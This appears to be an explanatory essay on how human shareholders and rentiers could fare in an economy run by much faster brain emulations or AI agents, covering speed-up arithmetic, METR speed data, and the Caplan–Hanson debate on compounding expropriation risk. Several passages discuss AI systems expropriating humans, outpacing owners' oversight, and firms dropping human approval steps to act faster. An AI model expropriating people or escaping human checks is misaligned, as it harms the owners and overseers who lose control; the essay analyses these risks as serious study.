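# The speed gap between fast AI economies and slow human property owners

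## Human owners in an economy run by faster minds

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence often consider a future in which machines do nearly all paid work and people live on shares, bonds, land, pensions, or payments from a state that taxes the owners of such things. People who live on property rather than work are called rentiers. The speed gap is a problem human rentiers would face if the machines running their companies also thought much faster than they did. A mind running at a thousand times human speed has a thousand years of thought and experience while a human shareholder has one. In an economy full of such minds, law, finance and politics could pass through generations of change within that year, and the shareholder's claims would have to survive all of it.

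In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes such an economy in unusual detail. The fast minds in his account are brain emulations. Most people who now raise the question have AI agents in mind, and these differ from emulations in ways that matter for property.

### Brain emulations and AI agents

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain. To make one, technicians would scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a model that processes signals the same way. Hanson (2016) explains in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that if the model is good enough, it responds to the world very nearly as the original person would. People could talk to it and persuade it to take a job. It would remember a childhood, have friends and bosses, and get tired.

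An em is more than a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

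An em differs economically from the person it came from in two ways. Its owner or employer can speed it up by adding hardware, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book illustrates the effect of copying on wages with a firm that fills a thousand programming vacancies by finding one very able, hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. When employers can do this, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. Hanson expects that once about a thousand people have provided scans that compete for jobs, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, and humans will be unable to earn wages.

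In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a research group on the digital economy, Hanson argues that ems would probably leave people few jobs that they do relatively well. Machines that are very unlike people leave them plenty of tasks at which they are better, but ems are so like people that an em with an advantage in one job probably has it in most jobs.

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals and carries out tasks with little supervision. Developers train it on data rather than copying it from a person, so it may lack the memories, family ties and weaknesses that would make an em familiar to us. It also has no natural human pace to compare its speed with, so counting its "years" of thought takes more care. But firms can copy it as freely as an em, and the number of agents can grow as fast as the supply of computers, while the human population grows over decades.

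In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain why wages would fade as a source of income once AI can do every essential task alone. In their model, output comes from physical capital and cognitive work, which both people and AI supply. In the long run, the share of income going to human workers varies with (H/S)^ω, where H is human cognitive work, S is the cognitive work of people and AI combined, and ω measures how well people and AI can replace each other. While AI is only a tool, ω is negative and human work remains a bottleneck. S cannot greatly exceed H, so workers keep a share. Once AI can do every essential task alone, ω is positive. S then grows with AI while H hardly grows, and the workers' share falls toward zero. Income goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, which Growiec and colleagues take to be computing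 hardware and robots.

In an em economy, by contrast, Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, but ems would earn them. Either way, humans would need property, and many have none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. Hanson warns that people without sufficient assets, insurance or charity could starve. A basic income funded by taxes on capital would help them, but it too is a claim on the fast economy, so the speed gap would still affect its recipients indirectly.

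### The age of em in numbers

Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so speeds vary. Managers and rulers run faster than their subordinates, and ems too inflexible to compete retire to a much slower and cheaper existence. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Their population grows quickly towards trillions, in a few dense cities of hot computer hardware unsuitable for human visitors. An em's working life lasts perhaps one or two subjective centuries (time as the em experiences it), or about five to ten calendar weeks.

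The world economy now doubles in size roughly every fifteen years. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or less, partly because factories today need only about one to three months to produce machines similar in quantity and value to their own, according to a passage of his book that Slate Star Codex quotes. With ems, a factory could make the workers too. Hanson also argues from history, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016). Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster again, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson calls this historical evidence a weak clue and uses one month as a working figure. Caplan considers that figure fantastical, and in a later exchange on Econlib he puts the chance of monthly doubling at no better than one in a million,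 even if ems arrive.

An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year. An investor who began the year with $10,000 and kept pace with the economy would end it with about $41 million. This growth is how humans in Hanson's scenario can be rich without working. They originally owned everything the em economy grew from, still control most of the Earth outside the em cities, and live what Hanson calls "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Their total wealth rises fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls.

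Hanson offers this as a reasonable hope, on the grounds that we seldom rob our own retirees and that ems might rely on the same legal and financial institutions as we do. Caplan objected that even a small risk in each em generation would add up to a large one within a human year. Hanson replied that he had never promised safety and could say little about what would happen after the em era ends.

That is a large concession, because Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two. Someone who retires at its start with thirty years to live would spend perhaps two of them in the era he describes and the rest in a period he does not forecast. Retired ems would be in much the same position, since they are also slow and live on savings in an economy that others run. Hanson therefore counts them as likely allies of human owners.

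### From emulations to AI agents

Nobody has made a human em, and nobody is close. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, announced the largest brain map to date, of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to the summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli and colleagues. An emulation also needs more than a wiring map, and by 2025 no laboratory had recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, even a worm.

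Hanson thought in 2016 that ems might come within about a century and that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all human jobs. Instead, AI agents are already at work, while brain mapping has got only as far as the fly. Hanson still defends the scenario in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, arguing that his analysis would be pretty relevant even if ems arrived late and took only a tenth of world income.

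The question about property arises even if there are only AIs and no ems. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, everything people have will depend on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. He compares humanity to senior citizens. Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly a fifth of their income to the old because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, whatever they feel about the old. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi goes further than those who expect AIs to keep hiring people, for instance to maintain data centres. He supposes that AIs may have no use for human labour, that people "could be pure rentiers", and that AIs would still respect their property for fear of disrupting capital markets.

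Retirees and younger taxpayers, however, live at the same speed. A pensioner who hears of a planned pension cut has as much time to organise against it as the government has to push it through. Patel's comparison therefore leaves out the speed gap that makes Hanson's retirees unusual.

### Calendar time and subjective time

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of years of thought and experience a fast mind has per calendar year. Hanson's figure of 1,000 is a convenient standard, though for AI agents it is an assumption rather than a forecast.

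| Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | What the interval might be for a human owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | reading a message from the bank |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | a first talk with a lawyer |
| 8 hours | 11 months | a night's sleep |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | the wait for a reply |
| 2 weeks | 38 years | a period of notice |
| 1 month | 83 years | one doubling of Hanson's economy |
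| 3 months | 250 years | the gap between company reports |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | the gap between shareholders' meetings |
| 4 years | 4,000 years | the gap between elections |
| 30 years | 30,000 years | a retirement |

The times in the subjective column shrink in proportion to speed. At k = 100, a two-week notice still gives the fast party nearly four subjective years. At k = 10, it gives twenty weeks, an ordinary amount of time for a human lawyer to prepare a case.

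These figures measure the time available for thinking, and there is some reason for caution in using them to infer how many laws change or firms fail in that time. If the economy doubles every calendar month, an em at k = 1,000 experiences one doubling every 83 subjective years, whereas our economy doubles every fifteen years. Hanson therefore expects the em world to seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours seems to us. A fund's manager can experience a lifetime of slow change during a month that its human owner experiences as four weeks of upheaval.

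### What owners have to do and what they can lose

Property is only partly secure unless its owner acts. An owner has to monitor what managers and debtors are doing and check that the accounts are true. When others propose to change the rules, the owner has to vote, as a shareholder or a citizen. When someone breaks the rules, the owner has to sue before a deadline passes or the assets vanish. And since no contract foresees everything, the owner has to renegotiate when conditions change. Each of these tasks takes calendar time, mostly for human reading, thinking and waiting, and each is worth much less once the damage is past repair. An owner who relied on quarterly reports from a firm of kilo-ems, Hanson's name for ems at k = 1,000, would check on the managers once every 250 years of their subjective time.

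An owner who fails in these tasks can lose the claim itself. The clearest case is expropriation, in which someone takes the property by force or through a change in the law, without adequate compensation. Owners can also lose their claims through fraud or a lost record of ownership.

Owners can also keep a legal claim while it loses value. Trammell gives the example of a cheap house in Kansas City, which has little to offer an automated economy. Its owner could hold perfect title to it while fewer and fewer buyers wanted it. Dilution is a milder form of this loss, in which an owner's share of total wealth falls although every legal right stays intact. Hanson predicts that this will happen to humanity as a whole, even as people grow richer. Dilution therefore need not hurt anyone's standard of living, but it does limit whom owners can outbid and what they can fund or resist.

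Owning property also differs from controlling how it is used. Caplan argued against Hanson that people who own most of the em economy would be "ultimately in charge", and that nobody pities General Motors shareholders for not assembling cars. Hanson, replying to a reader under Caplan's article, asked him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) develops the same doubt in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Investors already know far less than managers about the firms they own, and they have less reason to concentrate on any one of them. Managers who are smarter and faster than their investors, working in industries the investors barely understand, would widen that gap. Millidge thinks people could pass a practical point of no return while they still own most of the capital.

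Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from treating these losses as the same. Caplan infers control from ownership. Millidge accepts that people may live in great abundance but still expects them to lose control of the economy. The remedies also differ. A court can order the return of shares that were seized unlawfully, but it can't help an owner who still holds every share and whose part of the economy has shrunk to a thousandth of what it was, because nobody has broken a law.

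## What it means for an economy to run faster

The speed-up factor k measures how fast one mind thinks. A "fast economy" may mean one where each mind thinks quickly, many minds are at work, output is growing quickly, or laws and institutions keep changing. Any of these four can increase while the others barely change.

Suppose a pension fund employs one em lawyer at human speed and then buys a thousand times as much computing power. It could run a thousand copies of the lawyer at the old speed. In one day they would do a thousand days' work, but each copy would have only that day to think. Or the fund could run the one lawyer at k = 1,000. In the same day she would have 2.7 years, enough to learn a new branch of law, draft an argument, find the flaw in it and start again. The total amount of work is the same. But a human owner in a dispute with the thousand copies would face something like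 a very large law firm. The fast lawyer would have months to prepare between a phone call in the evening and another the next morning.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, makes the same distinction. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

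Neither purchase necessarily makes the economy grow. If the fund's opponents buy the same hardware, the two sides may produce a thousand times as many arguments about the same assets without producing any more houses or food. The law may not change any faster either, if human legislators keep to their usual schedule. But law can also change quickly without computers, since a human parliament can abolish a form of property in an afternoon.

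These quantities are already changing at different rates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the "AI population", the number of AIs of a given quality that available computers can run, could grow about 25-fold a year, because the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the models' efficiency about tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Yet the world economy still takes about fifteen years to double, and the time between elections has not changed.

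### Buying speed with hardware

Brain cells work in parallel, so engineers could divide an emulation among many processors. With more processors, each one handles fewer cells and finishes its step sooner, and the em thinks faster. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out Hanson's reasoning about the cost. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory, since she still has only one brain's contents to store. The cost of running an em for one calendar hour is then roughly

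cost = ck + m,

where c is the cost of computing at human speed and m is the cost of memory. Dividing by k gives the cost of one subjective hour, c + m/k, which falls slightly as the em speeds up. A given amount of thinking therefore costs about the same fast or slow, so wherever an early answer is worth anything, in a patent race or a falling market, employers have a reason to choose the fast one.

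The formula also implies a lowest sensible speed, below which slowing an em down further saves very little because memory has become the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate of this speed was one ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Retired ems can therefore make their savings last by running extremely slowly, but this widens the speed gap between them and whoever manages the savings.

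Customers of AI companies can already pay for speed, but on worse terms than under Hanson's rule. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token (a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word). A customer who gets the full speed-up therefore spends five times as much per minute for 2.5 times as much text, whereas under Hanson's rule the bill would rise only 2.5-fold.

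### Delays that remain

Signal delays feel longer to faster ems. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which feels like a full second at k = 1,000. An em at that speed waits at least one subjective second for a reply from a colleague 100 kilometres away. A reply from New York to London takes nearly a subjective minute, and at k = 1,000,000 it would take more than fifteen subjective hours. Fast ems therefore have good reason to crowd into dense cities, as Hanson expects them to. Delays also matter inside the machine, because processors that share one brain model have to exchange signals after every step. Beyond some speed they spend most of their time waiting for each other, however many the owner buys.

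Construction imposes a much longer wait. Take a factory that needs twelve months from first idea to first product, nine of them for design, negotiation and paperwork and three for building. Minds at k = 1,000 would cut the nine months to under seven hours. The building would still take three months, so the whole project would go about four times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, speeding up the thinking by a factor of k speeds up the project by

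1 / ((1 − f) + f/k),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

Fast minds would try to shrink the slow part, for instance by replacing trials with simulations or by designing quicker machines. But kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot arm that moves ten times as fast needs a hundred times the energy for each movement. Fast minds could also build many factories at once, which would increase total output but would not finish any single factory sooner. Hanson's monthly doubling depends partly on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves, and raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 would not by itself speed that up.

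Experiments are slow for similar reasons. A drug trial that follows patients for a year would last a thousand subjective years for a scientist at k = 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect AI to speed up research more in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development.

AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but need many of them. METR found in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step fails if there are too few computers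 to test the ideas that the extra labour produces. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest version of this worry, since labour has already grown a lot without hitting the limit, but he thinks a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

### How fast AI agents are now

Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring model in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026. At its highest setting it produces 103 tokens a second, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is about 4,600 words a minute, or thirty times the pace of ordinary speech, but much of this text is reasoning, and the answer takes nearly four minutes to begin. The model takes 44 minutes on an average task in the index, compared with a median of 13 for comparable models. The fastest model in the firm's *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*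 in July 2026 was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, but it was not among the most capable. For now, getting the best answer usually means a longer wait.

A better guide to k is how long an agent and a skilled person take to do the same job. METR reports that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete successfully, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents are faster partly because they type code more quickly, but mainly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite, and they have less to look up. METR gives no exact ratio because an agent's speed depends so much on which company runs the model and how.

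So on work of this kind, k is closer to ten than to a thousand. Other results are hard to convert into a value of k. Anthropic reports that its new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check. Either one very fast agent or hundreds of slower ones working in parallel could have done that.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This ratio compares people using two different models, so it isn't an estimate of how much faster an AI is than a person. But it suggests that human owners with good tools may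 work faster too.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Because its unit is hours, it is easily mistaken for a measure of speed. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. None of these findings shows how quickly a model works. A model with a 16-hour horizon could take two hours or two days to finish a 16-hour task.

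A tenfold rise in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours.

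The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike much of what lawyers and politicians do. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even there the models are improving. METR rated the newest "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had been clearly below it.

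### Critch's slow-motion comparison

Some writers expect a far larger speed gap than Hanson does. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch found that people who asked how AI could go wrong wanted a single story, and stopped worrying once they had thought of a way to prevent it. He began showing them a slow-motion film in which people on a railway platform barely move, then asked them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than we do. Such systems would get ten million years of experience in one human year, and people would seem to them about as active as plants.

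The figure of ten million comes from comparing transistors, which switch about a billion times a second, with fast nerve cells, which fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, have built an artificial synapse that also fires a billion times a second, and they put the average nerve cell's rate closer to 50.

Chips can switch roughly ten million times faster than nerve cells fire, but a single switch does much less than a thought. If imitating one firing of a nerve cell took a thousand switching steps in a row, the speed advantage would shrink to ten thousand times. Heat and delays between processors would reduce it further. Today's AI agents already run on such chips, and they finish their tasks several times faster than people.

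Critics of the comparison also object that, even if the ten million figure is right, processing speed isn't the same as ability. A mind that thinks ten million times faster must still act through machines and people that move at their usual pace, and some problems need information that thinking can't supply. An AI building a new power station would have to wait for the concrete to set. An AI that needed a human official's signature would have to wait for the official, though it could meanwhile prepare for every likely reply or approach a thousand other officials.

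The objection counts more against the number than against the conclusion Critch wants people to draw. The film slows events by somewhere between 26 and 100 times, and its passengers already look frozen. A gap of that size would be serious enough for human owners. Physical delay also won't protect owners in every case, because shares, bonds and bank deposits are mostly entries in computer records and can be transferred without building anything. The remaining human steps, such as an approval or a signature, protect owners only while firms keep them, and a firm that drops them can act sooner than its rivals.

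### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much smaller acceleration. They think AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. As an illustration, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In that decade, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

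Their account of nuclear weapons is the most detailed. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb around 200 days later. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, has less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the Americans would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

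If every process ran ten times faster, including human thought, the only difference would be the dates on which things happened. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people still think, learn and talk at the old pace and many institutions keep their fixed schedules. They also compare this to a century that lasts the usual hundred years but in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

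An owner in this decade would be far better off than k = 1,000 suggests. A quarterly report would cover two and a half years' worth of technical change, while a manager at k = 1,000 would have lived through 250 years in the same quarter. Both could be true at once if very fast minds had to wait for slow experiments. Even so, a legislature that sat for four years would see forty years' worth of new technology. It would be as if members elected in 1985 had stayed in office until 2025, dealing with the web, online banking, smartphones and cryptocurrency without facing another election.

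MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help such a legislature a good deal, but they still think that human brain speed and institutional schedules would delay good decisions. Trial and error would suffer most, because lawmakers often repair a bad property rule only after it fails, and a court may need years to establish that it did. In the compressed decade, the kind of asset the rule was written for might be obsolete before the first judgment.

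## The argument that small risks add up within a human year

In a June 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan argued that because ems live through millennia in one human year, even a 0.5% chance per generation of their expropriating humanity would add up to a chance of around 40% per human year. His objection could apply even if Hanson's grounds for hope, which were shared institutions and social ties between ems and humans, were strong, because they would have to keep working for millennia of em time.

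By ordinary standards, 0.5% per generation is a small risk. In a society that runs at human speed, a person retired for thirty years would face about a 0.6% chance of losing everything. At k = 1,000, the same thirty years contain 1,200 generations of 25 years each, so the owner would almost certainly lose everything.

### From 0.5% to 40%

Let p be the chance that a generation of ems expropriates humans, given that no earlier generation has. The chance that one generation leaves them alone is 1 − p, and the chance that n generations in a row do so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of loss is therefore

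loss = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.5%, the chance of loss reaches 40% after about 100 generations. Caplan gave neither the length of a generation nor the value of k. One human year holds 100 generations if each lasts ten subjective years at k = 1,000, or 25 subjective years at k = 2,500. The higher speed fits his phrase about millennia, but Hanson's typical em runs at k = 1,000. At that speed, with generations of 25 subjective years, a human year holds 40 generations and the chance of loss is 18%.

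| Speed-up factor (k) | One calendar year, 10-year generations | One calendar year, 25-year generations | One calendar year, 100-year generations | Thirty calendar years, 25-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 6% |
| 100 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 18% | 5% | 99.8% |

One argument for using the 100-year column is that ems don't have generations in our sense. Employers copy them as experienced adults. Hanson told MIT IDE that many copies last only a few hours, while the others work for about a subjective century. If the danger arises when new people take over from old ones, a century may be the better unit, which would lower Caplan's 40% to 5%.

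But this assumes that p stays at 0.5% when generations get longer. A ruler who holds office for a hundred years has four times as long to decide to rob the humans as one who holds it for 25. If the danger comes from the passing of time rather than from turnover, the risk should be measured per subjective year. Caplan's 0.5% per 25-year generation is about one in 5,000 per year. He picked it as an illustration, and nobody has direct evidence about the true figure for ems.

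### How secure a claim would have to be

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that an owner loses a claim still in force. If it is constant, the claim has a half-life, the time after which half of a large group of such claims would be lost. At k = 1,000, a claim needs a half-life of 1,000 subjective years to have an even chance of lasting one calendar year. That half-life corresponds to a loss rate of 1.7% per 25-year generation, more than three times Caplan's 0.5%. At Caplan's rate, the half-life is about 3,450 subjective years, or three and a half calendar years.

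Few people would want a pension with only even odds of paying out. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same constant-hazard model to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks, and its arithmetic also works for property claims. The period a claim has an 80% chance of surviving is only about a third of its half-life. An owner whose claim had a half-life of 1,000 subjective years could count on it with 80% confidence for less than four calendar months.

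Higher confidence requires a longer half-life. A 90% chance of keeping the claim for one calendar year requires a half-life of about 6,600 subjective years, and a 99% chance requires 69,000. A 90% chance of keeping it through a thirty-year retirement requires nearly 200,000 subjective years, about forty times as long as writing has existed.

### Risk that rises or falls

Caplan's formula gives every generation the same risk, but in a shorter assessment on Econlib he expects the risk to rise. Within a few generations, he argues, ems would have a separate identity and social world, and so the conditions for violent group conflict. Hanson's timetable supports him, because if an em's working life lasts five to ten calendar weeks, most of the ems who had human friends and colleagues would have retired within the first few months. If the risk starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with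 each 25-year generation, it reaches about 2.5% by the end of the year. The chance of loss within the year is then 45%, instead of 18% at a constant risk.

Risk might instead fall if ems came to depend more on institutions that protect everybody's property. Even if it stayed constant, owners who didn't know how large it was would have reason to lower their estimate the longer their property survived. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains that when a hazard rate is constant but unknown, each year of survival is evidence against the higher rates. If the rate were known, a thing's age would not help us predict how much longer it will last.

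This can change Caplan's result a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that ems would never expropriate humans, and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, with a 5% risk of expropriation per generation. The first generation's risk is then 0.5% on average, as Caplan assumed. But after the first year's 40 generations, the chance of loss is 9% instead of 18%, and it never exceeds 10%. Owners who got through that year could put the chance that they were living among dangerous ems at 1.4%.

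This comfort is limited in two ways. First, it depends on a real possibility that the risk is close to zero. If every kind of em society carries at least some fixed risk, Ord shows that the chance of survival eventually goes back to declining exponentially. Second, the passing of time has changed only what the owners know. Ord finds that a thing can become less robust every year while observers rightly expect it to last longer and longer, so owners could grow more confident while their relations with the ems get worse.

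### Choices that depend on one another

Multiplying the chances together also assumes that each generation decides independently. That is especially unlikely for ems, because most of them are copies of fewer than a thousand people. If last week's copies of a banker considered taking the humans' shares and decided against it, this week's copies, with the same character and much the same training, will probably decide against it too. If every generation repeated the first one's choice, the total chance of loss would stay at 0.5%, however many generations passed.

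Dependence can also work against owners. In the AXRP interview with Guive Assadi, the host, Daniel Filan, applied a version of Caplan's worry to AI agents. He supposed that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Here n is the number of agents rather than generations, so the danger doesn't depend on speed. With 100 independent agents, the chance that at least one expropriates somebody is 39%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%.

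Assadi conceded that this "does seem somewhat concerning". He answered that AIs might police one another, because a single theft would undermine a system they all use. He and Filan had been discussing the Cherokee, whose land white settlers kept taking until President Andrew Jackson stopped honouring the government's agreements with the Cherokee. Assadi thought the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan pointed out that it could hardly have policed its own president. The calculation for 1,000 agents therefore gives the chance of a first theft, and how much follows depends on whether anyone is strong enough to punish it and still wants to.

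### Partial losses, and which clock to use

In Caplan's argument, each generation of ems either leaves humans alone or takes everything they own. Most expropriation in history has been less complete, and Assadi expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property and others keep theirs. Filan asked him about a war that wipes out 10% of what humans own. If ems took a tenth at a time, again with a 0.5% chance per generation, humans would lose on average only 2% of their property in a year of 40 generations. In Hanson's economy they would hardly notice, because savings that double every month would make up a 10% loss in under five days. Even an owner who lost 90% would recover in three and a half months. An owner who lost everything could not recover this way, because there would be no savings left to grow.

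This makes the size of each loss as important as its frequency. It also helps Hanson's case, since a government that wants humans to keep investing has a reason to tax them rather than take everything they own. But Caplan had the worst case in mind. The passage by Hanson that he was attacking covers extermination as well as expropriation, and Caplan wrote that human dominance would end "with fire and blood".

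Caplan also measures the risk in subjective years. If the 0.5% risk applied to every 25 calendar years instead, it would be 0.02% a year however fast the ems ran, and the argument would fail. Whether subjective or calendar years are the right measure depends on what causes expropriation.

### Docile ems, and Hanson's reply

Caplan thinks his 40% figure follows from Hanson's picture of ems as people much like us, but he rejects that picture, so the figure isn't his own forecast. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like workers they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Caplan (2016) writes that most ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He expects humans to stay in charge of business and politics, and thinks ems so heavily selected for docility would be no serious threat even in the long run.

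The two economists tested how much depends on this. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80% of it wrong. Hanson's own count was 63%, or 31% without the disagreements that came from Caplan's view of ems as robot-like. Hanson had estimated that the human share of income would slowly fall, while Caplan answered that humans would hold all the wealth because ems would own nothing.

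Hanson argues that ems would not be docile, because employers want the most productive workers and the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He asked Caplan to name any who were. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he allows that ems may be somewhat more submissive than we are, but notes that people have varied in submissiveness before. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. The stronger Hanson's argument is, the harder it is for him to dismiss Caplan's point that small risks add up, because ems with ordinary human ambitions might want the humans' property.

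Hanson's only reply to the arithmetic itself was that "a reasonable hope" does not mean "don't worry", and that he could offer few guarantees. The book's *Introduction* warns that a collapse or big revolution could kill both humans and slow em retirees, and that how long they live depends mainly on the stability of em civilisation.

Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson should forget about guarantees. He said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and asked Hanson what, if anything, was wrong with it. That was a fair question, and Hanson's reply doesn't answer it. But Caplan had overstated his result. A 40% chance of loss in the first year leaves humans a 60% chance of getting through it, which one could still call a reasonable hope. Loss becomes more likely than not after about sixteen months, and its chance reaches 64% by the end of the second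 year. Hanson could also have pointed to the century-long careers in his book, which on the most favourable reading reduce the risk to 5% a year.

### Expected wealth and the chance of ruin

The calculation so far leaves out the 4,096-fold yearly growth in Hanson's economy. If an owner has a 60% chance of keeping her savings through a year, her expected wealth (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their chances) is still 2,458 times what she started with. After two years, her chance of having kept anything is 36%, but her expected wealth is about six million times the starting amount. Expected wealth would still rise more than fourfold each year even if owners had a 99.9% yearly chance of losing everything, since one thousandth of 4,096 is just over four.

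Expected wealth can be high even when most outcomes are zero, because a few enormous fortunes outweigh them. The chance of ruin depends only on how likely the zeros are. A retired woman might be offered a bet that would turn her $1 million in savings into $4.1 billion with a 60% chance and into nothing with a 40% chance. The expected value is about $2.5 billion, but she could sensibly refuse, because the first few million would buy most of what she wants and she would have no wages to fall back on if she lost.

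Economists have studied the same trade-off for human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use AI. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so at some point they should stop using it.

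When they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra money declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, Jones finds that people should carry on for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption of greater caution, satisfaction has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and they shouldn't start.

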